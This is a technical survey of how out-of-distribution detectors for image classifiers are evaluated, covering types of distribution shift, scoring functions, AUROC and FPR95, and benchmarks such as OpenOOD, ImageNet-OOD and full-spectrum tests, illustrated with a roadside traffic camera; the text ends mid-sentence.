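# Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Realistic and Continuous Distribution Shift

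## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A model learns statistical patterns from its training data, so its accuracy on new inputs depends on how closely they resemble that data. When an input differs too much, the model usually still returns an answer, often with a high probability and no warning. Engineers therefore add a second component, the detector, which scores how unusual each input is and flags those with high enough scores. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also count outlier, novelty and anomaly detection as OOD detection, since all of them bear on keeping an autonomous system safe.

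Suppose a highway authority uses a roadside camera to sort passing vehicles into cars, vans, lorries, buses and motorcycles. The developers trained its classifier only on daylight images from a single summer. Images from that source are in-distribution (ID), as is anything else that a test's designers choose to count as ID. Everything else is out-of-distribution (OOD). By December, it is dark at four in the afternoon, the camera's lens is dirty, and cargo bikes have started to use the road.

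### How the data can change

Let x be an image and y its correct label. Then p(x) describes how often each image appears, p(y) describes how common each label is, and p(y|x) gives the correct label for a given image, or the probability of each label if the image is ambiguous.

**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, images get darker when night falls earlier, but the correct label for a van is still "van". Hodge and colleagues list several causes: a failing sensor that blurs its pictures, more rain or fog than the designers planned for, training data that missed some conditions because they were rare or dangerous to collect, and use in a place the system was not built for, such as an American car on British roads. If the shift is severe enough, p(y|x) changes too. In thick enough fog, a grey shape that was clearly a van could be a van or a lorry.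 *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a study of how to respond to drift on a limited budget, describes p(y|x) as "approximately stable" when it blurs or recolours images.

**Semantic shift** occurs when inputs arrive that belong to none of the classes the model knows, such as the cargo bikes. A label that had zero probability in training now has some, so p(y) changes, and p(x) changes too because the images are different. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term label shift for a milder change in p(y), where the known classes look the same and only their proportions change, for example because a new warehouse brings more lorries.

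**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the same image now has a different correct label. Suppose the authority decides in January that pick-up trucks count as vans and no longer as cars. If the traffic itself hasn't changed, a detector that looks only at images cannot detect the shift, because its scores have the same distribution in January as in December. Only new labels or other news of the rule change can reveal the problem.

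Papers use these names differently. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define semantic shift as a change in p(y|x), but illustrate it with a new class, a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give a similar formula, with p(x) held fixed, and also use new categories as examples. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both new classes and relabelling. Distinguishing the two is still useful, because relabelling, unlike adding new classes, can leave the images unchanged.

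Researchers disagree more fundamentally about where OOD begins. For Tamang and colleagues, test data are OOD as soon as their distribution differs at all from that of the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors on image classification, uses a far stricter definition, under which nearly all of the new distribution must lie where the old one has almost no probability. A picture of a car is OOD for an animal classifier in this sense. The roadside camera's images are OOD by the first week of September under the looser definition, but may not be even in October under the strict one, because many afternoons still look like summer. Most of a slow change takes place between these two points, and neither definition measures how far it has progressed.

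### Scores and thresholds

Zhang and colleagues define the detector by a scoring function S(x) and a threshold λ. The function gives each input a number, higher for stranger inputs, and the detector flags the input when S(x) reaches λ. Nearly all the research effort goes into S, but the threshold determines how many alarms the authority's staff will have to deal with.

The oldest widely used score comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw number per class. The softmax function raises e to each of these numbers and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs add up to 1 and look like probabilities. Subtracting the largest output, called the maximum softmax probability, from 1 gives the OOD score. If the raw numbers for a car at noon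 are 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the largest probability is 0.96 and the score is 0.04. If the raw numbers for a cargo bike are 2, 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, the largest probability is 0.45 and the score is 0.55. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the bike but not the car.

These probabilities tend to be too high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, which is far too high as a measure of confidence. But detection depends only on how inputs are ranked, and the top probability still worked fairly well as a score because most real digits received even higher values.

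The second common score measures distance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, take an image's features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer (512 in one of their networks). They scale the list to length 1 and compute its distance to the features of every training image. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest, with k set to 50 for a dataset of ten classes and 200 for one of a hundred. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents one stray training image from determining the score. A cargo bike scores high if few training vehicles have features close to its own.

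Both scores depend on what the network has learned to represent. If it maps cargo bikes onto the same features as motorcycles, the detector will miss them with either score. Neither score is always better. Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ID data. They found that the softmax score worked better on new classes that are hard to detect, and the nearest-neighbour score worked better on easy ones.

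Sun and colleagues set the threshold using only ID data, typically so that about 95% of it passes. This requires no OOD examples, but the detector flags about 5% of ID inputs from the start.

### AUROC and FPR95

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every OOD input scores higher than every ID input.

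Suppose the authority tests its detector on 20 ordinary vehicles and 20 novel ones, with these scores:

| OOD score | Ordinary vehicles | Novel vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 18 |

Pairing each of the 20 novel vehicles with each of the 20 ordinary ones gives 400 pairs. Each of the 18 novel vehicles at 0.80 outscores all 20 ordinary ones, which gives 360 pairs. The two at 0.15 and 0.20 each outscore 14 ordinary ones, which adds 28. The AUROC is 388/400, or 0.97.

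FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its value can change with which group counts as positive, even when the detector and data stay the same. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. The threshold must then flag 19 of the 20 novel vehicles, which puts it at 0.20. It also flags 6 of the 20 ordinary vehicles, so FPR95 is 30%. Sun and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive. The threshold must then accept 19 of the 20 ordinary vehicles, which puts it just above 0.30. It also accepts 2 of the 20 novel vehicles, so FPR95 is 10%.

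Swapping which class counts as positive leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, but it changes what FPR95 measures. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that published work uses both conventions, and that some papers don't state which they use. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, defines OOD as the positive class but then describes FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data is classified correctly. Taken literally, that figure would be 5% for every detector, because the false positives would be the remaining ID data. Comparing two FPR95 values therefore requires checking the definitions first, and sometimes the code.

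More importantly for systems in use, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset, while a deployed detector has one threshold for all inputs. They tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with the threshold set to flag 5% of ID images. ODIN missed 4% of the images in one OOD dataset, 11% in another and 51% in a third, which consists of photographed house numbers. The AUROC for the house numbers was 0.90, which many readers would consider good.

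### Rare novelties and false alarms

Most test sets contain a much higher proportion of novel inputs than a road does. Suppose 1 vehicle in 1,000 on the road is novel, and the camera's detector flags 80% of novel vehicles and 5% of normal ones. Out of a million vehicles, it would flag 800 of the 1,000 novel ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 normal ones. About 1.6% of those 50,750 flags would be correct, or one novel vehicle for about every 62 normal ones.

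In general, if π is the share of novel inputs, t the share of them that the detector flags and f the share of normal inputs that it flags, the fraction of alarms that are right (the precision) is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

AUROC does not depend on π because it compares one random OOD input with one random ID input, regardless of how common each is. If the detector outputs only a flag or no flag, and ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.875 for any share of novel vehicles. But 94% of its alarms would be correct if half the vehicles were novel, and only 1.6% if 1 in 1,000 were.

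A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a stricter threshold would fix this. For half the alarms to be right while the detector still catches 80% of the novel vehicles, it could flag only about 1 in 1,250 normal vehicles. False-alarm rates below 1 in 1,000 cover a strip only 0.001 wide under the ROC curve, which can add at most 0.001 to the area. Two detectors could therefore perform very differently at the only false-alarm rates the authority can accept and still have the same AUROC to two decimal places.

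Researchers disagree about whether this property is an advantage. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats AUROC's insensitivity to class imbalance as a benefit, and uses balanced ID and OOD sets. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on OOD detection in graph data, cautions that AUROC can give overly optimistic results when OOD inputs are rare. Both views are defensible, because AUROC is a reasonable way to compare two scores but a poor way to predict how useful a detector's alarms will be. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the precision of the alarms against the share of novel inputs caught. This measure depends on the base rate in the test set. In one of their image tests, about two thirds of the images were OOD, so even a random detector would have scored 67%. Precision measured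 on such a mixture is a poor guide to precision on a road where 1 in 1,000 inputs is novel.

The base rate also changes during a gradual shift. With the same detector, precision rises from 1.6% to about 14% when novel vehicles reach 1 in 100, and to 64% at 1 in 10. Alarms are therefore least trustworthy at the start, when a warning would be most useful. The overall flag rate hardly helps at that stage either, because it rises only from 5% with no novel vehicles to 5.075% with 1 in 1,000. Only a method that accumulates evidence over many inputs might detect that difference.

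### Detection and robustness

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying unusual inputs, and it is scored with a measure such as AUROC. It differs from robustness, which means classifying those inputs correctly and is scored by accuracy on shifted inputs. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, and the two goals conflict to some extent. For example, training a classifier to ignore lighting makes it more accurate at night, but may also remove the information from its features that would show an image was taken at night.

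Only detection makes sense for the cargo bikes. None of the five labels is correct, so there is no accuracy to preserve, and the useful response is a flag. For a van at dusk, robustness is better if the developers can achieve it, because "van" is still the correct label and flagging every vehicle after sunset would produce more alarms than the staff could handle. Part of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark reflects this preference. It counts photographs of known classes with a changed appearance (covariate-shifted ID data) as ID, and a detector scores lower for flagging them.

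That rule assumes that the classifier still labels the shifted inputs correctly. Wang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle's perception system trained on cars by day. At night its performance may fall even if the categories are familiar, so they want a detector for covariate shift too. Under their proposed measure, outlier-aware accuracy, an accepted input counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly, and a flagged OOD input counts as correct only if the classifier would have labelled it wrongly. By this measure, the detector should accept the van in light fog and flag the van in dense fog, and the boundary between them moves whenever the classifier improves.

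Safety engineers have a reason to flag even inputs that a model labels correctly. Hodge and colleagues work from the operational design domain, the written statement of conditions in which a system should operate safely. The safety guarantees do not apply outside those conditions. If the authority approved the camera for daylight only, it has grounds to want a flag at night even while every label is right, because nobody has shown that the labels will stay right. A flag may call in a human, switch the system to a safe fallback or lead to new data and a new model, and these responses differ greatly in cost. What should count as OOD therefore depends on what the flag is for. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in this purpose, and a ranking of detectors for one purpose may not hold for another.

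Concept shift falls outside both. If the labeling rules change so that pick-up trucks count as vans, the old classifier gets every pick-up truck wrong, even though the images look the same as before. Fixing this requires new labels and retraining.

### How shift unfolds over time

Nothing so far has involved time, but a deployed camera collects images over time. Most of the vocabulary for describing shift over time comes from research on concept drift, which studies data arriving in sequence. That field often uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution, including a change in p(x). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a drift by the positions in the stream where it begins and ends, and calls the distance between them its width. A sudden shift has width zero, as when a contractor replaces the camera overnight with one that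 has a different lens. A gradual shift has a width above zero and can happen in two ways.

Shift that is gradual in the ordinary sense can take two forms. In one, old and new inputs coexist and the share of new ones rises, as when cargo bikes become more common. Each image shows either a familiar vehicle or a cargo bike, and the first bike may score as high as the thousandth. In the other, every input changes a little at a time, as when dirt builds up on the lens. No image stands out from those of the day before, and all the scores rise slowly together. The drift literature reserves "gradual" for the first form and calls the second "incremental"; *CaDrift* (2026), a generator of artificial drifting data, uses the words this way. A detector has to pick out a few unusual images in the first case and detect a change across all the images in the second. The *Framework* paper covers sudden drift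 and the rising share, but not incremental drift.

Shifts also recur, as night does every day and winter every year. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as its example of recurrence. A detector that treats each winter as new will raise the same alarm every year. On a real road, shifts follow a mix of patterns: the days shorten, the lens gets dirtier until somebody cleans it, the number of bikes grows, and the council suddenly changes the street lights.

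The severity of a shift, meaning its amount, is separate from its timing. A researcher can add artificial fog to a photograph at any density from 0 to 1. If the test set contains photographs at many densities in no particular order, the test is graded, and it can show the density at which accuracy collapses or the detector starts to respond. The test is gradual only if density rises over time. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* represents severity and timing separately. A transformation T(x; α) alters the image x by an amount α, and a schedule sets α at each time t. The same transformation can be used with a schedule that jumps, climbs slowly or cycles.

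Suppose the authority adds fog of random densities to 1,000 images and runs the detector on them twice, first shuffled and then in order from clear to dense. If the detector scores each image by itself, every image gets the same score both times, and the AUROC against a set of clear images is identical. But only the ordered run has a detection delay, which is the time or number of inputs between the start of the shift and the first alarm. The ordered run is also the only one that can show whether a monitor that compares this week with last week detects the shift, or whether a model that keeps updating itself on incoming images adapts to the change or gets worse. A severity scale also doesn't specify how fast the shift happens. Fog can go from clear to dense in twenty minutes, while a lens can take a year to degrade.

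Most evaluations have not tested how data changes over time. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well different neural architectures perform as data changes over time, reports that earlier work focused on static shifts or jumps from one domain to another and rarely examined sequential drift, especially in real-world data.

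## Tests that use a separate dataset

In the most common test of an OOD detector, researchers train a classifier on one image dataset, pick a second dataset whose classes do not appear in the first, and measure how well the OOD scores separate images from the two. For example, the roadside camera's developers could mix held-out summer photographs of cars, vans, lorries, buses and motorcycles with another organisation's photographs of tractors, and compute the AUROC.

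### The standard protocol

Wang and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with establishing this kind of test for deep networks. Later researchers kept the design but chose their own datasets. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of OOD data, which makes results hard to compare. Some researchers had also tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they used for the final test, which inflates the results.

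Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 to fix both problems. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the procedure is:

1. Train the classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning, and keep the other 9,000 as ID test data.
3. Choose OOD datasets with different classes, and delete any images that overlap with CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, lost 1,203 images this way.
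4. Tune the detector using only the 1,000 ID images from step 2 and 1,000 OOD images, from 20 classes that appear nowhere in the OOD test data.
5. Score all the test images, compute the AUROC for each OOD dataset against the ID images, and average the results within each group of datasets.

Some methods also train on example OOD images. Zhang and colleagues require these images to come from different classes than the OOD test images. The first version of their benchmark did not ensure this, so part of the test was ordinary classification of classes the network had already seen.

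### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD datasets resemble the ID data more than far-OOD datasets do, so they are harder to detect. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 other classes), because both show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

This kind of grouping is difficult for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are varied. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group contains iNaturalist (photographs of wild species), Textures and OpenImage-O. "Near" therefore refers to similar content in the CIFAR-10 test but to poor detector performance in the ImageNet test, so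 the ImageNet near group is harder than the far group because of how the groups were formed.

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods and found no overall winner. Four of them show how much the ranking changes:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
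| RotPred | 0.927 | 0.966 | 0.765 | 0.900 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

RotPred trains the network to predict both an image's class and the angle by which it has been rotated. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer of the network and simplifies the rest. Of these four methods, ASH is the worst on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The networks differ as well as the datasets, so the table can't show which causes the reversal. Either way, a developer could not pick a detector for the roadside camera from one column of the table.

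The choice of OOD data matters even more for Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on extra images from outside its classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.986 for Outlier Exposure over six OOD datasets, against 0.934 for a normally trained network with the same softmax score. On larger datasets, Outlier Exposure did worse than normal training. They traced this to the extra images, which resembled the OOD test images in the tests on small datasets. Performance fell as the distance between the extra images and the OOD test images increased.

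Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Outlier Exposure had the best near-OOD result (0.883), but the near-OOD group included images much like its extra training images. On the far-OOD group it reached 0.814, behind RotPred's 0.884. Some of its success therefore depends on knowing roughly what the OOD data will look like. When inputs change slowly, an operator seldom has examples of what they will eventually become.

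### Other differences between two datasets

Two datasets usually differ in more than their classes. Their makers may have used different cameras, cropping or compression. A detector can separate the datasets by these differences without responding to the new classes. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular OOD datasets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial.

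Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that a detector can score almost perfectly by relying on such differences. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and built a score from the means and standard deviations of its first layer's outputs. These statistics reflect an image's style, such as its contrast and texture, and contain very little information about which digit it shows. The style score reached an AUROC of 0.998 against notMNIST, a set of printed letters, and 0.999 against pictures of clothing, compared with 0.888 and 0.994 for the softmax score. A near-perfect result on this test is therefore not evidence that a detector can recognise new classes.

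The opposite problem occurs when an OOD dataset contains ID images. For example, ImageNet-O includes a "pastry dough" class as OOD, although ImageNet has a class for dough. A detector that correctly accepts those images as ID is scored as wrong.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove both problems and isolate semantic shift. They drew their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the 1,000 standard classes, so that both sides came from the same collection process. They then removed:

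- every class above or below an ID class in the WordNet hierarchy of terms, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream"
- every class of living thing, because the hierarchy is unreliable there (it does not link "herbivore" to "cattle", for instance)
- classes that people can't reliably tell apart from an ID class by sight, such as violas and violins.

The manual selection took 20 hours and a final check took 6 more. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

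Recent detectors lost most of their advantage over the softmax score on ImageNet-OOD. Averaged over 13 networks, a version of ASH scored 0.901 on OpenImage-O, against 0.846 for the softmax score, but on ImageNet-OOD it scored 0.795 against 0.798. The best of the nine detectors beat the softmax score there by less than 0.01. This suggests that much of the earlier gain came from detecting differences between the collections.

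A test on untrained networks supports this explanation. A network with random weights has learned nothing about any dataset, so its outputs shouldn't distinguish ID from OOD images, and the AUROC should be 0.5. It was close to 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors tended to rate blurred images as OOD and noisy images as ID, so some of their response to blur and noise doesn't depend on training.

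Removing all living things also removed some of the hardest cases, such as telling one dog breed from another. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) designed ImageNet-X around those cases in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 558 parent classes and split each group, so that, for example, dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. The ID and OOD sets each have 500 classes and 25,000 images, all from the same source.

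They tested nine detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. NegLabel, which adds text labels for things outside the ID classes, had the highest AUROC on the usual far-OOD datasets, at 0.948. On ImageNet-X it scored 0.722 and ranked eighth. NegPrompt, which learns its extra labels from a few ID images, had the highest score on ImageNet-X, at 0.810.

CLIP complicates the meaning of OOD because its training data covers a huge range of images and probably includes many dogs of both breeds. In ImageNet-X, an image is OOD if its class is missing from the list of names that the designers gave the model. The test shows whether a detector can recognize images whose class is not on that list, which is a different ability from detecting something absent from the training data.

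### Full-spectrum detection

None of these tests includes familiar classes whose appearance has changed. For the roadside camera, a test that compares summer vans with summer tractors leaves out vans at dusk. In the full-spectrum study, Yang and colleagues proposed adding covariate-shifted ID images to the ID side of the test. The detector must then flag new classes and accept known classes even when their style is unfamiliar.

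Their digit test adds house-number digits and handwritten digits from a second collection to the MNIST images. The house numbers come from SVHN, which is far-OOD in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test but counts as ID here because it shows the digits 0 to 9. With printed letters as the OOD data, AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.325 for the softmax score and from 0.899 to 0.290 for ODIN, which refines that score. A value this far below 0.5 means the detectors usually scored the ID digits as more OOD than the letters.

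The same study found similar failures in a medical test. Yang and colleagues trained a network to recognise COVID-19 using 4,944 chest X-rays from the Valencia region, and added 375 chest X-rays from two other sources as covariate-shifted ID data. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.113 when the OOD images were CT scans. A detector using this score would usually flag a chest X-ray before a CT scan, although only the CT scan is the wrong kind of image for the system.

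They also proposed a remedy, a score called SEM. It is the logarithm of

p(x) / p(xₙ),

where p(x) is the estimated probability of the network's final features and p(xₙ) is that of the style features from the first layer. If content and style are independent, dividing removes the style and leaves the content. SEM reached 0.995 on the CT scans. But in the same medical test it managed only 0.525 against the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues tried SEM on six standard OOD datasets, without covariate-shifted ID data, it averaged 0.737, well below the softmax score's 0.934. Removing style seems to discard information that is useful when the OOD images really do look different.

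OpenMIBOOD (2025) extends the full-spectrum design to three areas of medical imaging, with 14 datasets sorted into covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD groups. It evaluated 24 detectors and found that conclusions from everyday photographs did not hold for medical images, so a hospital can't rely on an ImageNet ranking to choose a detector.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added three sets of covariate-shifted ID images: ImageNet-C, with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise; ImageNet-R, with artistic renditions of the classes; and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes. The AUROC on near-OOD data fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors:

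| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 |
| MOS | 0.729 | 0.662 |

SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients in the network's last layer. MOS, which sorts images into groups of classes before picking a class, had the smallest drop of all the methods. The highest near-OOD result, 0.697, came from SHE on a network trained with AugMix, which randomly alters the training images.

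The averages hide how badly the softmax score did on the shifted images. AUROC is an average over pairs of ID and OOD images, so the full-spectrum value A is a weighted average of two others:

A = (1 − s)A₀ + sA₁,

where s is the share of ID test images that are covariate-shifted, A₀ is the AUROC for the ordinary ID images alone and A₁ is the AUROC for the shifted ones alone. The test has 45,000 ordinary ID images and about 50,000 shifted ones, so s is about 0.53. With A = 0.608 and A₀ = 0.760, A₁ works out at about 0.47. In other words, the softmax score was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing a known class in a new style from a new class.

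In the ImageNet-OOD study, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.480, and the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.369.

Noda and colleagues point out that these tests change the style of the ID images but not of the OOD images. Their second benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, includes corrupted, artistic and newly collected images in both sets. The nine CLIP-based detectors scored 0.04 to 0.07 lower on it than on ImageNet-X, and their ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.90). The drop is smaller than in Zhang and colleagues' results. This may be because the style changes in both sets, but it may also be because Zhang and colleagues used a different kind of network from CLIP.

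Their third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses naturally occurring shifts in two datasets from WILDS, a collection for studying how models perform when place, time or other conditions change. One dataset contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with 91 ID and 91 OOD classes, and its covariate shift comes from new camera locations. The other contains satellite images of buildings and land use, with 31 ID and 31 OOD classes, and its covariate shift comes from images taken in different years.

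On the satellite images, every detector was close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.514 and 0.564. On the wildlife images, the AUROCs ranged from 0.576 to 0.787. NegPrompt, the best detector on ImageNet-X, came last on the wildlife images.

These low values partly reflect how poorly CLIP classified the ID images, since the detectors depend on its ability to recognize the ID classes. Without extra training, CLIP correctly classified only 8% of the ID wildlife images from familiar camera locations and 20% of the ID satellite images from familiar years. Better classification did not reliably improve detection, however. A few training examples per class raised accuracy on the wildlife images to as much as 45%, but the detectors with the highest AUROCs on that dataset used no such training.

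### The dispute over what to flag

Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag a familiar object in an unfamiliar condition. Zhang and colleagues argue that the detector should accept it, because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new. A system also typically withholds its answer when the detector flags an input, so flagging the dog would discard a correct answer.

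But the classifier often gets covariate-shifted images wrong. When Zhang and colleagues added these images, the classifier's accuracy on the ID side fell from 76% to 54%. A detector that met their target perfectly would accept every image on the ID side, including the 46% that the classifier got wrong.

Wang and colleagues treat semantic and covariate shift separately, and count flagging either one as a success. Max-Logit, a detector that uses the largest raw class output as its score, separated ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.867. For semantic shift, its AUROC was 0.803 on easier new classes and 0.751 on harder ones. The practical argument for flagging either kind of shift is that an operator can see a change in appearance immediately, but can't see a drop in accuracy until someone checks the labels. The drawback is that harmless changes also raise alarms.

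Several other research groups argue that the detector should flag everything the model gets wrong, including ordinary images, which is called failure detection. This matches what most operators care about, since an unusual picture does no harm if the model labels it correctly. However, scoring a detector this way requires correct labels, and the target changes each time the developers retrain the classifier. Failure detection also doesn't separate errors that need different fixes. A mislabeled van in clear daylight may call for a better classifier, while a cargo bike calls for a new class. For that reason, Yang and colleagues argue in the ImageNet-OOD study that detecting new classes is still useful for systems that keep learning.

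Suppose the roadside camera's detector makes these seven decisions. The last three columns show whether each one is right under each target:

| Input | Classifier's label | Detector | New classes only | All changed inputs | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at noon in July | Car (right) | Accepts | Right | Right | Right |
| Van at noon in July | Lorry (wrong) | Accepts | Right | Right | Wrong |
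| Van at dusk | Van (right) | Flags | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Van in thick fog | Lorry (wrong) | Flags | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Car covered in snow | Van (wrong) | Flags | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Bus through a dirty lens | Bus (right) | Accepts | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Cargo bike at noon | Motorcycle (wrong) | Flags | Right | Right | Right |
| **Right decisions** | | | **4 of 7** | **6 of 7** | **5 of 7** |

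The detector is the same in every column, and all three targets agree on only two of the inputs.

In the ImageNet-OOD study, Yang and colleagues found equally large differences on real data when they combined ImageNet-R with ImageNet-OOD. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.480 for detecting new classes and 0.761 for detecting the classifier's errors. For Max-Logit, the figures were 0.404 and 0.689. Max-Logit reached 0.867 in Wang and colleagues' test because it responds strongly to ImageNet-R, but that response is a fault when the target is new classes.

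The ranking of two detection scores can also reverse depending on whether the target is new classes or errors. On ordinary ImageNet photographs against ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit beat the softmax score by 0.007 at finding new classes and lost by 0.028 at finding errors. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the new classes almost identically, but Max-Logit gave more normal scores to ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. This helps when the target is new classes, because those photographs count as ID, and hurts when the target is errors.

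Wang and colleagues' outlier-aware accuracy, which rewards accepting images the classifier labels correctly, produces a similar reversal. For a normally trained network, outlier-aware accuracy averaged over all thresholds was 0.661 with the softmax score and 0.655 with the energy score, which combines all the raw class outputs. The energy score had the higher AUROC over their covariate and semantic tests, at 0.794 to 0.781. Both gaps are small, so neither score is clearly better.

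The choice of target matters more when the shift is gradual. As daylight fades, the classifier at first still labels vans correctly, so a detector should flag them only if its target is any change in the input. Later the classifier starts to make mistakes, and a detector meant to catch errors should flag the mislabeled vans. If the target is new classes, the detector should accept the vans all evening, however many the classifier gets wrong. Benchmark designers have to choose a target before they can judge whether an alarm is early, late or false.

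### Fixed collections and gradual change

A held-out dataset test measures how well a detector's scores separate two fixed collections. This is useful for comparing detectors under controlled conditions, especially when both collections come from the same source. But the test omits most of the information needed to predict behaviour under gradual change, even when the underlying data contain it. For example, the satellite images in Wilds-FS-X come from different years, but Noda and colleagues combine them into one test set with no time order.

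The full-spectrum tests also average results across different amounts of shift. Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 images from ImageNet-C cover 15 kinds of corruption at 5 severities each. A detector that handles mild blur well and severe blur badly can therefore get the same result as one that is mediocre at both.

The proportions of the test set are arbitrary too. In the wildlife part of Wilds-FS-X, 64% of the images are OOD. That share reflects how the designers divided the classes and is a poor guide to how often a camera would record a new species. The overall share of OOD images doesn't affect AUROC, but the formula for full-spectrum detection shows that the share of ID images that have shifted does. With Zhang and colleagues' figures for the softmax score, the AUROC is about 0.76 when no ID images have shifted, 0.73 when 10% have, 0.62 when half have and 0.47 when all have. Their published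 value of 0.608 corresponds to a system in which about 53% of ID images have shifted. A deployed system might be at that level for only one week during a long decline in performance.

This calculation is still too simple for a real shift because it assumes that only the share of shifted images increases, while their mixture of corruptions, renditions and new photographs stays the same. On the road, the fog also thickens and the lens gets dirtier, so the AUROC for the shifted images would change over time. Researchers can create a time order by showing a detector several held-out datasets in sequence, but each change of dataset is a sudden jump. For example, a test that compares July at noon with December at dusk has no images from the months in between.

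## Tests that vary the amount of shift

To test intermediate amounts of shift, researchers can either sort a large collection of existing images by distance from the training data or make new images at chosen severities. Both approaches quantify the shift, so a test can show how much shift it takes before performance changes.

### Sorting images by distance

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that deciding whether an image is OOD runs into the paradox of the heap, in which removing grains of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap, yet nobody can say which grain made the difference. Most benchmarks decide by label, which gives odd results for borderline images. "African bush elephant" counts as a new class for a model that knows "African elephant", and a photograph labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which the model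 also knows. ImageNet-OOD excludes such cases, which its designers removed by hand. Long and colleagues keep them and measure how far each image lies from the ID data.

Their benchmark, Incremental Shift OOD (IS-OOD), uses CLIP's features, which are similar for matching images and texts. They wanted one distance for semantic shift and another for covariate shift, but large image collections rarely have labels for style. Text is easy to edit, so they learned the separation from text:

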